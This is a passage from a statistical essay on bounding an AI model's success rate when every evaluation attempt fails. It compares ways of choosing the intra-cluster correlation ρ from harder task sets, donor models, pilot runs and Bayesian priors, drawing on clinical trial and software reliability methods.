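A single cluster can also change an estimate a lot. In *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of over 1,000 Australian family doctors, ρ for whether a visit involved a blood-related problem was 0.027. Excluding one doctor, who dealt with such problems in more than half of visits, lowered ρ to 0.011.

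### Tasks that a model never solves

AI benchmarks often contain many tasks that a model seems unable to solve at all. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, Nguyen (2026) ran a coding agent based on a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, on software-repair tasks. The unchanged agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them, solved ten every time, and solved the other 35 in some attempts. In a separate experiment with 231 tasks, five versions of the agent made four attempts each, and 135 tasks went unsolved in all 20 attempts. AI agents did much of the experimental work and analysis, and Nguyen notes that "verified" in the paper does not mean reviewed by a human, but the result of every run is public.

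The agent succeeded in 200 of 1,024 attempts (19.5%) on the 128 tasks. Nguyen calculates that the variance within tasks is 34% of what it would be if attempts were independent, so ρ is about 0.66. If we drop the 83 tasks that the agent never solved, the success rate on the other 45 rises to 55.6% and ρ falls to about 0.39.

| Tasks included | Success rate | ρ | Repeat-success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
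| All 128 | 19.5% | 0.66 | 73% |
| The 45 solved at least once | 55.6% | 0.39 | 73% |

We can predict ρ for the full set of 128 tasks from the 45 solvable ones and the full set's 19.5% success rate, if we assume some quantity is the same in both. Assuming the same ρ gives 0.39, the same latent correlation gives 0.35, and the same CV gives 0.08. The estimate from all 128 tasks is 0.66. Only assuming the same repeat-success probability gives this value, and it must, because tasks without successes don't affect that probability. In the running example, a ρ of 0.39 gives a beta-binomial bound of 4.1% after 200 failures, while 0.66 gives 6.8%.

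For neonatal deaths, assuming a constant latent correlation gave a close estimate, while assuming a constant ρ gave one that was far too high. Here both estimates are too low. In the neonatal data, the outcome became rarer for babies in every unit, much as if every task had become harder. The full set of coding tasks contains the same 45 tasks plus 83 on which the agent almost never succeeds.

We can't tell from a few attempts whether such tasks are impossible or just very hard. Nguyen points out that a task the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved after eight attempts. Two modified versions of the agent later made eight more attempts in total at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The other 76 remained unsolved after all 16 attempts.

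Public data with far more attempts per task show how gradually the number of unsolved tasks can fall as attempts increase. Singh and Singh used a release with 10,000 attempts by the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 140 programming-contest tasks from the CodeContests benchmark. Their measured success rates imply that about 118 of the 140 tasks would go unsolved in 16 attempts, and about 100 in 1,000. In the actual 10,000 attempts, 87 tasks had no success. Whether a task's success probability is zero or one in 10,000 hardly affects ρ, because either way the task contributes almost nothing to p or to the repeat-success probability, but the difference matters to someone who makes thousands of attempts.

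### Which way the error runs

A ρ measured on easier tasks can be too low for a harder set if the model's success rate is at or near zero on many of the harder tasks. If the model can't solve a few of the easier tasks, but the hard set consists mostly of tasks it can't solve plus a few ordinary ones, the hard set has the higher ρ. The evaluator's upper bound on the success rate is then lower than her 200 failures support. In the worked example, she would report 3.4% instead of the correct 6.5%.

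The error reverses if every hard task is hard for the same reason. The model might then succeed about 1% of the time on each task, and because these rates differ so little, a borrowed ρ of 0.3 would be far too high. The resulting bound on the success rate would be looser than necessary but still safe. However, a ρ that is too high also understates what users who keep retrying could achieve.

The 83 tasks that Nguyen's agent never solved, for example, have a low ρ. The two modified agents later made 664 attempts at these tasks and succeeded ten times, on seven tasks, a success rate of 1.5%. Depending on how the ten successes were divided among the seven tasks, the Fleiss–Cuzick estimate of ρ is between 0.07 and 0.16. That would give a bound between 1.9% and 2.5% after 200 failures, compared with 6.8% using the estimate from all 128 tasks. Ten successes are too few for a precise figure, but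 ρ is lower here because the eight earlier failures had already ruled out nearly every task that the agent could solve reliably.

How well the correlation carries over therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator chose the hard tasks. If she kept only tasks that this model had failed several times before, she has removed most of the tasks with a high p_i, and a low ρ is credible. If experts wrote new tasks that they expected to be hard, the set may still include an occasional task that is easy for the model. Even the estimate from all 128 tasks, 0.66, could then be too low, because if the repeat-success probability stays at 73%, ρ approaches 0.73 as the overall success rate falls.

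Fitting a beta distribution to the easier tasks and extrapolating from it doesn't solve the problem. Singh and Singh fitted the beta-binomial model to success counts from 64 attempts per task and compared its forecasts with the measured success rates. They added half a success and half a failure to each task so that no task's estimated success probability was exactly zero. The table shows the average chance that 1,000 attempts at a task all fail.

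| Benchmark and model | Beta-binomial forecast | From measured success rates |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 0.001% | 0.21% |
| MATH (competition mathematics), Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 72.3% | 68.1% |

For GSM8K, the lower end of the 95% interval around the measured value is more than 85 times the forecast. The model succeeded on more than 20% of attempts at each of 126 of the 127 problems, and on 13 of 10,000 attempts at the remaining one. A beta distribution fitted to these problems has almost no weight near zero, so it can't account for that one hard problem. An evaluator who used this distribution for a harder benchmark would be extrapolating from problems the model can solve to problems it mostly can't.

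In the other three cases the forecast overstates failure, by between 6% and 43%. The beta distribution has only two parameters to describe both the tasks with success rates near zero and the differences among the solvable ones, and fitting one group well can worsen the fit to the other. For a dangerous capability, overstating failure is the more worrying error because it makes the model look safer against a persistent user. The size of the error also depends on whether half-successes are added. Without them, the measured figure for CodeContests is 71.3%, much closer to the forecast.

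An evaluator can check her transfer assumption on the easier tasks before she relies on it. She could sort those tasks into difficulty bands, estimate the repeat-success probability in each, and see whether it falls along with the success rate or stays roughly level. The bands should be based on something other than the model's results, such as how long each task takes a human expert, just as Jawad and colleagues grouped babies by length of pregnancy rather than by survival. Sorting by the model's success rate would group tasks with similar rates and make ρ look small in every band. Even with well-chosen bands, she would have to assume that the trend continues from success rates she can measure down to one too low to measure.

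## Can an earlier model or a pilot run supply the value?

An evaluator could also keep her own tasks and borrow ρ from another model, or make a small pilot run before the main evaluation. An earlier model is usually weaker than the new one, so if the new model fails all 200 attempts, the earlier one probably failed them too, and its results can't be used to estimate ρ. A borrowed estimate therefore has to come from a stronger model, or from an earlier model on tasks where it had some success. The evaluator must then assume that success rates vary across tasks in much the same way for both models.

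### Four models on the same banking tasks

*Bank-World* gives enough detail to test that assumption. Four models made eight attempts at each of 25 single-turn tasks, where the agent gets one request, and 25 multi-turn tasks, where a simulated colleague answers questions and changes instructions. For each model it reports the success rate p̂ and pass², the share of pairs of attempts at the same task in which both succeeded. These give

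ρ = (pass² − p̂²) / (p̂(1 − p̂))

which is the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator in another form. For Gemini on the multi-turn tasks, it is (0.203 − 0.133)/0.232, or 0.30.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Single-turn ρ | Multi-turn success rate | Multi-turn ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0.41 | 36.5% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 0.62 | 44.0% | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 0.22 | 36.5% | 0.12 |
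| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 0.56 | 42.5% | 0.75 |

The estimates are slightly too low, because the square of a noisy average is, on average, larger than the square of the true value. With 25 tasks this bias is only about 0.01. Random error matters more. A standard approximation for the standard error of ρ, which assumes normally distributed data, is

(1 − ρ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (n(n − 1)(K − 1)))

This gives between 0.06 and 0.09 for the values in the table. The gap between Grok and Sol on the multi-turn tasks is 0.63, far too large to be noise. The dependence of ρ on the success rate can't explain it either, since the two success rates are only six percentage points apart. Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none on every attempt, while Sol solved five on every attempt and never solved 11 others.

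In the running example, the ρ of 0.12 from Grok's results gives a beta-binomial bound of 2.2% after 200 failures, and the ρ of 0.75 from Sol's results gives 8.0%. An evaluator who happened to have Sol's results would therefore report a bound more than three times as high as an evaluator who had Grok's.

### When a new model gains a few tasks outright

A larger benchmark shows how ρ can change from one model to the next. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. They report a standard error across tasks for most of the models. Squaring it and multiplying by the number of tasks gives the variance of the observed task scores. That variance equals p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/20), so we can solve for ρ. Their standard error formula, read literally, counts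 some of the sampling noise twice. Correcting for this would lower the values below by less than 0.05, and the high values by much less.

| Model | Success rate | ρ | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.57 | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 0.57 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.85 | 147 | 231 |

GPT-5.4's ρ would have worked well for GPT-5.6 Sol, but either model's ρ would have been much too low for GPT-6 Astra. Astra succeeds slightly less often overall, but its results are closer to all or nothing. After 200 failures, a ρ of 0.57 gives a bound of about 6%, and 0.85 gives about 10%.

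Extra training can have the same effect on a single model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on separate tasks of the same kind, its success rate rose from 5.7% to 13.3% and ρ rose from 0.31 to 0.52. A value measured before fine-tuning may therefore be too low for a version that a determined user has fine-tuned.

Success rates can rise abruptly from zero. The UK's AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. No model had finished it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder. Earlier models' completion results were all failures, so they gave no value of ρ to borrow.

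One network range is a single task, so it can't provide an estimate of ρ by itself. But suppose an evaluation had 20 tasks like this one, and the new model solved one of them 30% of the time and never solved the others. Its overall success rate would be 1.5%, its repeat-success probability would be 30%, and ρ would be 0.29. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the success rate on that one task were 60%, ρ would be 0.59. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better, because the 95% intervals for the two completion rates, 7–65% and 26–88%, overlap widely. Even so, an improvement of that size on one task could double ρ while the success rates on the other 19 stay at zero.

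### Changes in the tools, the budget and the grader

p_i also depends on the scaffold and the grader, so a borrowed value can be wrong even if the model is the same. *Bank-World* notes that pass² is the probability of two fresh successes only if the execution set-up stays fixed.

*CUA-SWE* compares agents that can only read code and run commands with agents that can also see and operate the running application. Some of its tasks depend on material such as imported drawings or graphical reference cards. An agent without screenshots might fail most of these, while one with screenshots might solve them often. A ρ measured under one kind of access would then be a poor guide to the other, because the change affects some tasks more than others. A token budget can have a similar effect. If an agent cannot finish a long task within the budget, p_i is zero, however well the agent does on the earlier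 steps.

Changing the grader matters most when successes are rare. In *Bank-World*, a second AI judge agreed with the main one on whether an attempt fully succeeded in 97.8% of single-turn and 98.6% of multi-turn attempts. This rate of disagreement hardly matters when 40% of attempts succeed, but at a 1% success rate the disagreements could outnumber the real successes. Suppose the true success rate is 1% with ρ = 0.5, and a new grader wrongly passes a random 1% of failed attempts. The apparent success rate doubles, and ρ drops to 0.25 because the false successes are scattered across tasks. If the false successes were all on the same task, ρ could rise instead.

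### How precise is a pilot run?

A pilot run avoids the differences between models because the evaluator tests the right model with the right tools on a few of the tasks. But so few tasks give an imprecise estimate. If ρ = 0.3 and she makes ten attempts at each of eight tasks, the approximation above gives a standard error of 0.15, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.59. Unlimited attempts at the same eight tasks would only reduce the standard error to 0.11. To reach 0.05 with ten attempts per task, she would need about 61 tasks, three times as many as in the evaluation she is planning.

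Medical trialists have studied this problem because they often run a pilot before a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015), a simulation study, concludes that pilots are usually too small to estimate the ICC precisely enough to plan the main trial. Sample sizes calculated from a pilot's estimate are also likely to be too low, unless the pilot includes many clusters and many people.

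A pilot estimate from few clusters has a skewed distribution, so it is more often too low than too high. With normally distributed data, eight clusters of ten observations and a true ρ of 0.1, about one pilot in seven would give an estimate of zero or less. An evaluator who accepted that estimate would treat her later attempts as independent.

Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 170 pilot trials and found a median of four clusters per arm, or typically eight in total. The median was the same whether or not a pilot reported or planned to report an ICC, which suggests that few researchers chose the size with the ICC in mind. The tutorial *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* adds that pilots this small can't estimate even a proportion precisely. With ten clusters of about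 50 people and an ICC near 0.10, a pilot might only show that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%.

The advice in this literature is to combine sources. In *Is a pilot study useful*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues recommend using the known patterns of ICCs for similar outcomes alongside the pilot's own estimate. Simpson and colleagues warn against relying on a single pilot, but think researchers should report its ICC because many imprecise estimates can together provide useful evidence. AI evaluators could contribute similar evidence by publishing the number of successes on each task.

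### Pilots that leave out the hardest cases

A pilot on tasks that the model almost always fails usually gives no estimate of ρ, because it produces no successes. At p = 1%, ten attempts at each of eight tasks produce no successes 57% of the time if ρ = 0.1, and 79% of the time if ρ = 0.5. Evaluators are therefore likely to distort the result by reporting ρ only for pilots with some successes, or by piloting on tasks they know the model can solve.

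Leaving out pilots without successes removes mostly the strongly correlated ones. The same happens when averaging estimates from full evaluations, and small pilots make the loss severe. Suppose an evaluator pilots many task families, each with five tasks and ten attempts per task. The success rate is 2% in every family, but ρ is 0.05 in half of them and 0.6 in the other half. Under the beta-binomial model, the weakly correlated half makes up 72% of the families that have a success and therefore an estimate. The families left out are also the ones most like an evaluation in which every attempt fails.

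Choosing tasks for their difficulty can be worse. To pick tasks for fine-tuning, Li and colleagues first estimated how often the model solved each candidate. For two of their three training runs, they kept only tasks with an estimated success probability between 0.08 and 0.60, because a model learns little from tasks it always fails or always solves. If every p_i really lay in that range, ρ could not exceed 0.32, whatever the distribution. If the probabilities were spread evenly across the range, ρ would be 0.10. *CUA-SWE* used trial runs to calibrate difficulty, partly to find out which tasks were trivial and which were beyond the tested agent. A benchmark tuned away from both extremes will tend to have a lower ρ than the population of real tasks.

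The repeat-success probability would still be usable, as it was for Nguyen's coding agent, if the selection removed only tasks that the model never solved, but not if it also removed the tasks that the model solves reliably. An evaluator should therefore find out which tasks the designers discarded, and why, before using the pilot's estimate.

### Checking a borrowed value against later data

Past evaluations can show whether a way of borrowing ρ would have worked:

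1. Choose a model that almost always failed a set of tasks, and for which someone has since collected much more data.
2. Choose the donor, and any adjustment for its higher success rate, using only results that were available at the time.
3. Calculate the bound that the borrowed ρ would have given after a run of failures.
4. Estimate ρ from the later data and calculate the bound again.
5. Suppose the success rate equalled the borrowed bound. Using the later ρ, find the chance that every attempt in the original run would fail. If it is well above 5%, the borrowed value made the bound too tight.

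Comparing the later success rate with the bound is not enough to check ρ, because a success rate of one in a thousand will be below almost any bound, even one based on a badly wrong ρ.

The data from Li and colleagues allow only an approximate version of this check, because the models were not evaluated years apart. The next table covers models that succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on one group of about 100 tasks. It compares each model's own ρ, from 20 attempts per task, with the value an evaluator would have borrowed from GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. GPT-5.4's values are 0.57 for car insurance, 0.43 for bank IT support and 0.63 for consulting. The table omits two results for Qwen3.5-9B because the paper gives conflicting success rates for them.

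| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Own ρ | Bound with own ρ | Bound with GPT-5.4's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Mistral-Large-3 | 1.3% | 0.16 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Car insurance | Grok-4.3 | 2.6% | 0.15 | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Car insurance | o3-pro | 3.0% | 0.16 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Bank IT support | Mistral-Large-3 | 1.2% | 0.10 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Bank IT support | Grok-4.3 | 1.8% | 0.25 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
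| Bank IT support | Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2% | 0.68 | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Consulting | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 2.0% | 6.5% |

Each bound is what an evaluator would report after 200 failures on 20 tasks. In two rows, the model's success rate exceeds the bound based on its own ρ, but a model with that success rate would rarely fail all 200 attempts.

Using GPT-5.4's ρ would have been cautious in six of the seven cases, sometimes by a wide margin. Much of that caution comes from not adjusting for GPT-5.4's far higher success rate, because ρ usually falls as successes get rarer.

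In the exception, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-Large-3 each succeeded in 24 of 2,080 attempts on the same bank tasks, but Qwen's successes were more concentrated. The standard errors imply that one task accounts for at least two-thirds of them, while Mistral solved no task more than seven times in 20. An evaluator who borrowed Mistral's ρ for Qwen would have reported an upper bound of 2.1%. But with Qwen's own ρ, a model with a 2.1% success rate would fail all 200 attempts 41% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Borrowing GPT-5.4's ρ would give a bound of 4.5%, and a model with that success rate would still fail every attempt 15% of the time. Even the later data are thin, because Qwen's ρ of 0.68 depends almost entirely on one task in 104. An evaluator who didn't draw that task would have found a much lower value.

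### Use the upper limit of the donor's estimate

An evaluator who borrows the central estimate has roughly even odds of using a value that is too low. The same problem arises in planning ordinary trials. Teare, Hayman and colleagues (2013), in *Sample size requirements for pilot randomised controlled trials with continuous outcomes*, found that researchers who plan a trial using the standard deviation from a 70-person pilot can be only about 50% confident of achieving the intended power. To address this, Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, illustrate how to inflate the pilot's estimate using its confidence interval.

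For ρ, this means using a one-sided 95% upper limit, or the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors if the donor had many successes. The table shows the effect for the four models on *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks, assuming ρ stays the same for a model that fails 200 times.

| Donor | Estimate of ρ | Upper limit | Bound from the estimate | Bound from the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
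| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.30 | 0.44 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.75 | 0.85 | 8.0% | 9.8% |

Because the upper limit for ρ and the bound on the success rate can each be wrong 5% of the time, the combined claim has a confidence level of at least 90%. Using 97.5% limits for both would raise that to at least 95%. For estimating what a persistent user could achieve over many more attempts, the donor's lower limit for ρ is the cautious choice.

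The upper limit allows for noise in the donor's estimate, but not for real differences between models. GPT-5.4's upper limit on the bank tasks is about 0.50, well below Qwen's 0.68. Using the highest value among several donors is safer. If the new model's ρ were a random draw from the same population as four donors, it would exceed all of theirs one time in five, and an evaluator would need 19 donors to reduce that to one in 20. New models may not be random draws, however, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests. The highest upper limit in the table gives a bound of 9.8%, which is not much tighter than the 13.9% bound that requires no donor. To make better use of the lower values, an evaluator would need a prior distribution for ρ, which specifies how likely she thinks each value is.

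## How much does a Bayesian analysis depend on its prior for the correlation?

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior distribution by the likelihood of the data, then rescales the product to sum to 1 to get the posterior distribution. An evaluator who sets priors for both p and ρ always gets an estimate of ρ, even after 200 failures. But when p is close to zero, the likelihood is flat in ρ, so the estimate comes largely from the priors.

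### An example with two possible correlations

Suppose an evaluator thinks that ρ is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of 200 failures, averaged over all values of p, is 0.71% if ρ = 0.1 and 3.74% if ρ = 0.9. The posterior probability that ρ = 0.9 is therefore 3.74/(3.74 + 0.71), or 84%.

The weight rises because strong correlation makes a run without successes more likely. If p is 3%, the model fails all 200 attempts with probability 1.4% when ρ = 0.1 and 46% when ρ = 0.9. If p is 0.01%, the probabilities are 98.6% and 99.7%, so seeing only failures is little evidence for one correlation over the other. How far the weight moves therefore depends on how plausible the evaluator thought the higher success rates were before the run.

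The next table repeats the calculation with narrower priors on p. The bounds are the values that p falls below with 95% probability, before and after the run.

| Prior on p (uniform) | Bound before the run | Bound after 200 failures | Posterior weight on ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 95% | 10.1% | 84% |
| 0 to 10% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 83% |
| 0 to 1% | 0.95% | 0.93% | 62% |
| 0 to 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.095% | 51% |

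In the last two rows, the bound after the run is almost the same as the bound before it, so an evaluator who reported "below 0.1%" would be reporting her prior. The uniform prior in the first row isn't neutral either. It gives only a 1% chance that p is below 1%, which is a strange belief about tasks the evaluator expected to be beyond the model.

### Priors built from earlier estimates

Medical trialists have many published ICCs to draw on. *Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates*, by Turner, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2005), combines such estimates into a formal prior that allows for differences in their relevance and precision. Researchers had previously chosen a value informally after looking at earlier estimates. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial* describes a trial for stroke patients with incontinence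 whose planners used the method because they had no robust estimate of their own.

A crude version for AI uses the seven results from Li and colleagues' business tasks in which a model succeeded in at most 3% of attempts. The ρ values were 0.09, 0.10, 0.15, 0.16, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.68. If the evaluator weights these values equally and gives p a uniform prior, her bound after 200 failures is 4.5%, and the weight on 0.68 rises from 14% to 33%. Without the 0.68, the bound would be 2.5%. That value comes from Qwen3.5-9B, whose successes fell mostly on one of the 104 tasks, so that task nearly doubles the bound.

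The full method would treat each estimate as uncertain, so the result would depend less on the exact Qwen estimate. But that estimate, near 0.7, is imprecise, so the true value could be near 1, which would loosen the bound further. The evaluator would also have to judge how relevant each model is to hers, which she can't determine from Li and colleagues' data.

She can also ask people who know the tasks. *Determining the Sample Size for a Cluster-Randomised Trial Using Knowledge Elicitation* (Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) combines hierarchical modelling of the ICC with knowledge elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements. When successes are rare, the repeat-success probability is the natural quantity to ask experts about.

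### Default priors on the spread between tasks

Many evaluators will fit a random-intercept logistic model and accept a default prior on σ, the standard deviation of the tasks' log-odds, rather than set a prior on ρ.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use half-normal priors for such standard deviations in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale sets its width. The scales in their worked examples range from 0.1 to 1. They describe the priors in one example as "mildly informative", which is accurate when a model succeeds about half the time.

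The same prior on σ implies a different prior on ρ when p is tiny. The table converts the prior's 95th percentile for σ into ρ, assuming that log-odds are normally distributed across tasks.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | σ is below this with 95% probability | ρ at that σ if p = 50% | ρ at that σ if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

With a scale of 0.5 and a success rate of 1%, the evaluator is 95% sure that ρ is below 0.015, so she is assuming that her attempts are nearly independent. Even at ρ = 0.015, her upper bound on the success rate after 200 failures would be about 1.6%, against 1.5% for independent attempts. At a success rate of 1%, ρ = 0.5 requires a σ of about 5, and even the wider prior, with a scale of 1, gives less than a one-in-a-million chance that σ is that large. Nguyen's coding agent had a ρ of 0.66, though at a higher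 success rate, so it seems rash to use a prior that rules out such values, and 200 failures can't correct a prior that does.

The prior on the average level matters as well. Several of Luettgau and colleagues' models give the overall mean on the logit scale a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before any data, that prior gives a success rate below 1% a probability of about two in a million. After 200 failures in 200 independent attempts, p has a posterior median of 1.9% and a 95% upper bound of 3.6%. Even the median is above the exact bound of 1.5%. This prior makes the AI model look more capable than the data suggest, while a tight prior on σ makes the failures look more informative than they are. An evaluator who uses both priors has no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

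These priors were reasonable for the data they were written for. In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning over about 8,000 questions, which is enough data to outweigh any mild prior.

### Keeping the variance away from zero

Some analysts want only a point estimate of σ that isn't zero. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, note that multilevel models fitted to few groups often estimate the group-level variance as zero, even where zero is implausible. They add a penalty to the likelihood, which is equivalent to taking the peak of the posterior under a weakly informative prior. Gelman (2011), a coauthor, explains that this prior is a gamma-family density that equals zero at σ = 0, so the posterior must peak at a positive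 value.

Their suggested default is a gamma prior with shape 2 and a rate λ that approaches zero, which makes the prior density roughly proportional to σ. When the ordinary estimate is zero, the penalised estimate is about one standard error above zero. This works well in a linear model, because the likelihood falls as σ grows and keeps the estimate from moving far from zero.

When all 200 attempts fail, the best achievable likelihood is 1 for every σ, because the average log-odds can fall without limit. The penalised estimate of σ is therefore the value that maximises the prior alone. For a gamma prior with shape 2 and positive rate λ, that value is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A penalty designed to prevent an estimate of zero can thus produce an extremely large one.

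### What AI evaluation tools do when every attempt fails

Luettgau and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial model to results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task and setting. They used this model because the attempts at most tasks either all passed or all failed, and a plain binomial model fits such data badly. They describe this pattern as common in agentic evaluations.

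The model's parameter φ equals α + β in the notation used here, so ρ is 1/(1 + φ) plus a small addition for the model's separate task effects. The prior on φ is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.1, which gives ρ a median of about 0.13 and a 10% chance of exceeding 0.5. This implied prior on ρ stays the same however small p is, unlike the one implied by the half-normal prior on σ, so it is a more sensible starting point when successes are rare.

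If the evaluator combines this prior on φ with a uniform prior on p, 200 failures raise the probability that ρ exceeds 0.5 from 10% to about 25%, and her bound on p is about 4.8%. That is close to the beta-binomial bound at ρ = 0.5 and far from the bound of about 2.3% she would get by fixing ρ at its prior median. Large values of ρ have a big effect on the bound even though the prior gives them little probability.

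When only some tasks fail every time, a hierarchical model estimates their success rates partly from the results of the other tasks, which is called partial pooling. Suppose success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with a mean of 40% and ρ = 0.3. A task that fails all ten attempts then gets an estimated success rate of 7.6% instead of zero, because the other tasks make a rate of exactly zero unlikely. If every task fails every time, there are no successes to pool, and the estimates depend on the priors or on other AI models in the dataset.

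Relying on those other models assumes that every model has the same φ. The GAIA analysis uses a single φ for its four models, so if one had failed every attempt, its ρ would have come from the other three. The four models tested on *Bank-World*'s multi-turn tasks had ρ values from 0.12 to 0.75, so a shared φ can be badly wrong for any one model.

A separate prior for each task can cause more trouble. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each question its own Dirichlet prior, which for yes-or-no outcomes is a beta distribution, and computes posterior averages with simple formulas. If that beta is uniform, a task that fails all ten attempts gets an estimated success rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. The average over 20 such tasks is also 8.3%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%, although the exact upper bound for that average is 1.5%. This happens because 20 independent uniform priors together put about 95%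 probability on an average between 37% and 63%, even though each one is spread evenly over all success rates. The problem matters much less for the competition mathematics on which *Don't Pass@k* tests its method, because models succeed more often there.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies hierarchical models such as the beta-binomial to repeated runs of a single AI system and reports better accuracy than competing methods on small budgets. Its confidence intervals rely on large-sample (asymptotic) approximations, so its results on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence about a run without successes.

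The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software is meant for people who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models. Exploring the data first is sensible, but exploring 200 failures would not help anyone choose between values of ρ.

### Taking the worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who certify safety software have a similar problem, since their systems are supposed to pass every test. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not require a complete prior. The assessor states a few beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 70% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000". She then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer after the tests.

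Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for independent tests. The worst prior puts all its weight on a few isolated values. Nobody believes this prior literally, but it gives the most pessimistic interpretation of the evidence that the stated beliefs allow. As the assessor adds more detailed beliefs, the answer approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

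The method is easy to apply to the running example. Suppose an evaluator is willing to say only that, with probability θ, the model can't solve any task of this kind. For the claim that p is below b, the worst prior puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, in a population where the model always solves a share b of the tasks and never solves the rest. Such a model fails all 200 attempts with probability (1 − b)^20, so the posterior confidence in the claim is

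θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^20)

For b = 5%, this is 74% if θ = 0.5, 87% if θ = 0.7 and 96% if θ = 0.9. So to become 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, she must have started out almost 90% confident that the model had no ability. If she could assume that the attempts were independent, her confidence would exceed 99.9% in all three cases.

Suppose she is 70% confident that the success rate is at most 0.1%, instead of exactly zero. The worst prior then spreads that 0.1% evenly over all tasks, which makes a long run of failures less likely than any other arrangement would.

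| Attempts at each of the 20 tasks, all failed | Confidence that p is below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% |

More failures make her less confident. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on every attempt would probably have succeeded at least once in 2,000 attempts. But a model that always solves one task in twenty would fail every attempt if she drew none of those tasks, whether she made 20 attempts or a million.

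Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, prove a similar result for correlation between successive runs of a program. If the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, a long enough run of tests without a failure eventually undermines her confidence, unless she also allows that the program might be perfect. In one example, with 100,000 failure-free tests, a prior weight of just 0.35% on positive correlation raises the 99% bound on the failure rate from 0.0047% to 10%. They also find that a few failures can restore confidence, because perfectly correlated runs would all have had the same outcome. Likewise, in an AI evaluation, a single success among ten attempts at a task rules out ρ = 1.

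They advise assessors to gather other evidence, before testing begins, against pessimistic explanations such as tests that happened to be easy or a checking program that missed the failures. For an AI evaluation, the counterparts would be an unlucky draw of tasks and a grader that misses successes.

Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, because different claims about the same system have different worst priors. A high ρ is the cautious assumption for the overall success rate, but a low ρ is cautious for the chance that users who keep retrying eventually succeed, so no single prior is cautious for both.

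### Who should choose the prior?

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the common complaint that priors are subjective. Evaluators usually know something about how a model will perform, from related models and from the difficulty of the tasks, and stating that knowledge as a prior lets other researchers criticise it. An unstated assumption, such as the independence behind a bound of 3/N, is harder to challenge. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior before seeing the data and asks whether they look plausible. With independent attempts, the normal prior on the logit scale described earlier gives 200 failures in a row a probability of about four in a million, so this check would show an evaluator who expected the model to fail that the prior didn't express her view.

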